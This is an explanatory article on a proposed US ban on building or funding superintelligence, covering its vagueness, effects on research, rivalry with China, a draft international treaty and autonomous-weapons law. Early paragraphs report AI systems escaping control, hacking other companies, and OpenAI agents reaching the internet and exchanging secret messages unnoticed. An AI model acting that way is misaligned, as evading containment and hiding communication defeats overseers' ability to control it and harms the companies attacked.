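Reason's main objection is that leading developers' current models already have the listed traits. It quotes the sponsors' press release, which said that today's systems "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. If that is right, nobody could lawfully put new money into OpenAI or Anthropic from the day the ban took effect, even if neither company had built superintelligence.

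The objection is correct as a reading of the listed traits, but the sponsors may not mind that the ban would cover existing models, because they may already consider those models too dangerous. They announced the bill after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had worked out how to reach the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

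The sponsors' September summary suggests a milder answer. The new agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", which implies that a developer could repair a model and keep using it. But a ban on possessing a system with even one of the traits leaves little room for repairs unless it exempts developers making them under supervision. Investors would need the same exemption to fund the repairs.

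A second complaint is that the bill is vague. Reason reports that it uses "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly designing and building better AI) only once and does not define it. The phrase "could lead to" is very broad, though the list of six traits narrows it. "Greatly accelerate" is a matter of degree. "Automate" is worse, because programmers have for years used software that automatically tries out different settings for a model, which already automates part of AI research. A court would probably not treat such a tool as a precursor to superintelligence, but a fund that backs the company selling it would want more certainty than that when the maximum sentence is 20 years. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids.

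In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill. A bill that kept only the first of that bill's six traits, automating AI research, would be shorter and easier to explain. But it would give funders of the leading developers little relief, because that trait has the best published evidence.

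### Useful research, and the race with China

Critics can also say that the bill would stop valuable work. According to Roll Call, Casar answers that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke enthusiastically about possible "medical breakthroughs". His reply is fair with respect to the pause, because many useful scientific models need far less than 10²⁵ operations.

This reply is weaker for the precursor traits, which Reason describes without any minimum amount of computation. A university might, for example, use a $2 million grant to train a small model that predicts how chemicals affect the body. The model would help chemists find new medicines, but it could also help someone design a poison. If it counts as assisting the design of chemical weapons, the university could not legally develop it, and the foundation that gave the grant could not legally fund it. The foundation would be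 in a worse position than most investors, because a research grant names the project it pays for. The sponsors could reduce the problem by covering only systems that provide help well beyond what a trained chemist can find in a library.

Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads a campaign group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Some people in the industry support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

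The remaining dispute is about other countries. President Trump told the UN in September that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry may rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not address the worry that a Chinese developer would carry on. To address that, the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

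The funding ban is relevant to this dispute because it could apply to American investments abroad. A pause on training applies only within the country, so a developer might move to a country without one. Any American investors could not lawfully keep funding it there, and it would have to replace them. That would be a serious obstacle for a company that needs tens of billions of dollars a year, but much less of one for a project that a foreign government was willing to fund.

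### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted the kind of agreement that the bill would have American diplomats pursue. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but people could keep using current AI applications that are safe. Verification is a key part of the plan because the members would not trust one another. The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

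Its abstract describes controls on training and research and does not mention finance or assistance. Private investors would be affected only through the laws each member passed to carry out its promises.

An explicit rule on financing might matter less inside the coalition than it did for nuclear weapons. Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty have targeted financing partly because its members have no direct control over weapons production. An agreement that included the United States and China would apply directly to the leading AI developers. Once training above some limit was a crime in California, anyone who knowingly funded it there could be prosecuted as an accomplice under ordinary criminal law, even if neither the treaty nor the statute mentioned funders.

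Finance would matter more for developers in countries that stayed out of the agreement. Suppose a laboratory in such a country plans a training run above the limit, and a Californian fund offers it $300 million. If the agreement required members only to stop such training on their own territory, the United States could allow the investment without violating it. If the agreement copied the assistance clause of the cluster munitions convention, the United States would have promised not to help "anyone" do the training, and there would again be disputes about whether investment is assistance. If it explicitly prohibited financing and required members to apply the ban to private persons, as Nigeria and Timor-Leste wanted in the nuclear negotiations, Congress would have to pass a law prohibiting the fund's investment.

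Congress could model a law for that last case on the outbound investment rule, which already restricts American investment in foreign AI by country. The new statute could restrict investment according to whether the recipient's country had joined the agreement.

The proposed limits on research would also affect funders whom a limit on training might miss. Scher and colleagues would stop research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second kind might include a method for training powerful models on small groups of ordinary computers, which inspectors could not easily find. Such a project might need only three researchers and $500,000, so its most likely funder is a foundation, a university or a government science agency. These bodies usually know exactly what a grant is for, so they could not argue, as a pension fund could, that their money never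 reached the researchers, or, as a bank could, that they lent it for general purposes.

A financing clause could also help with verification. A large hidden data centre needs loans, equipment and electricity contracts. If banks had to ask what such loans were for, they would create records that inspectors could examine. This would do little to detect a small research project, whose costs would look like those of any other research project.

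### Autonomous weapons

International talks on AI have gone furthest towards a ban in the case of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. No treaty devoted to autonomous weapons is in force, so no assistance clause yet applies to those who finance them.

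Earlier protocols to the convention suggest that a new one might not prohibit assistance. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids members to use them or transfer them to anyone, but not to make them or help someone else make them. A bank that lent money for a factory would therefore not be financing anything that the protocol prohibits. States in this forum also decide by consensus, so any military power can block a clause it dislikes. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have broader prohibitions partly because governments that wanted a ban negotiated them elsewhere. If governments did the same for autonomous weapons, the drafters would probably copy the words "assist, encourage or induce", as they did in 2008 and 2017.

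Even then, the principal act would be making or using the weapon. A company that trains a general-purpose model does not make a weapon merely because an army could build one around it, and the company's investors are further removed. Investors would face more legal risk if the developer adapted the model for a banned weapon under a military contract and then raised money to carry out that contract.
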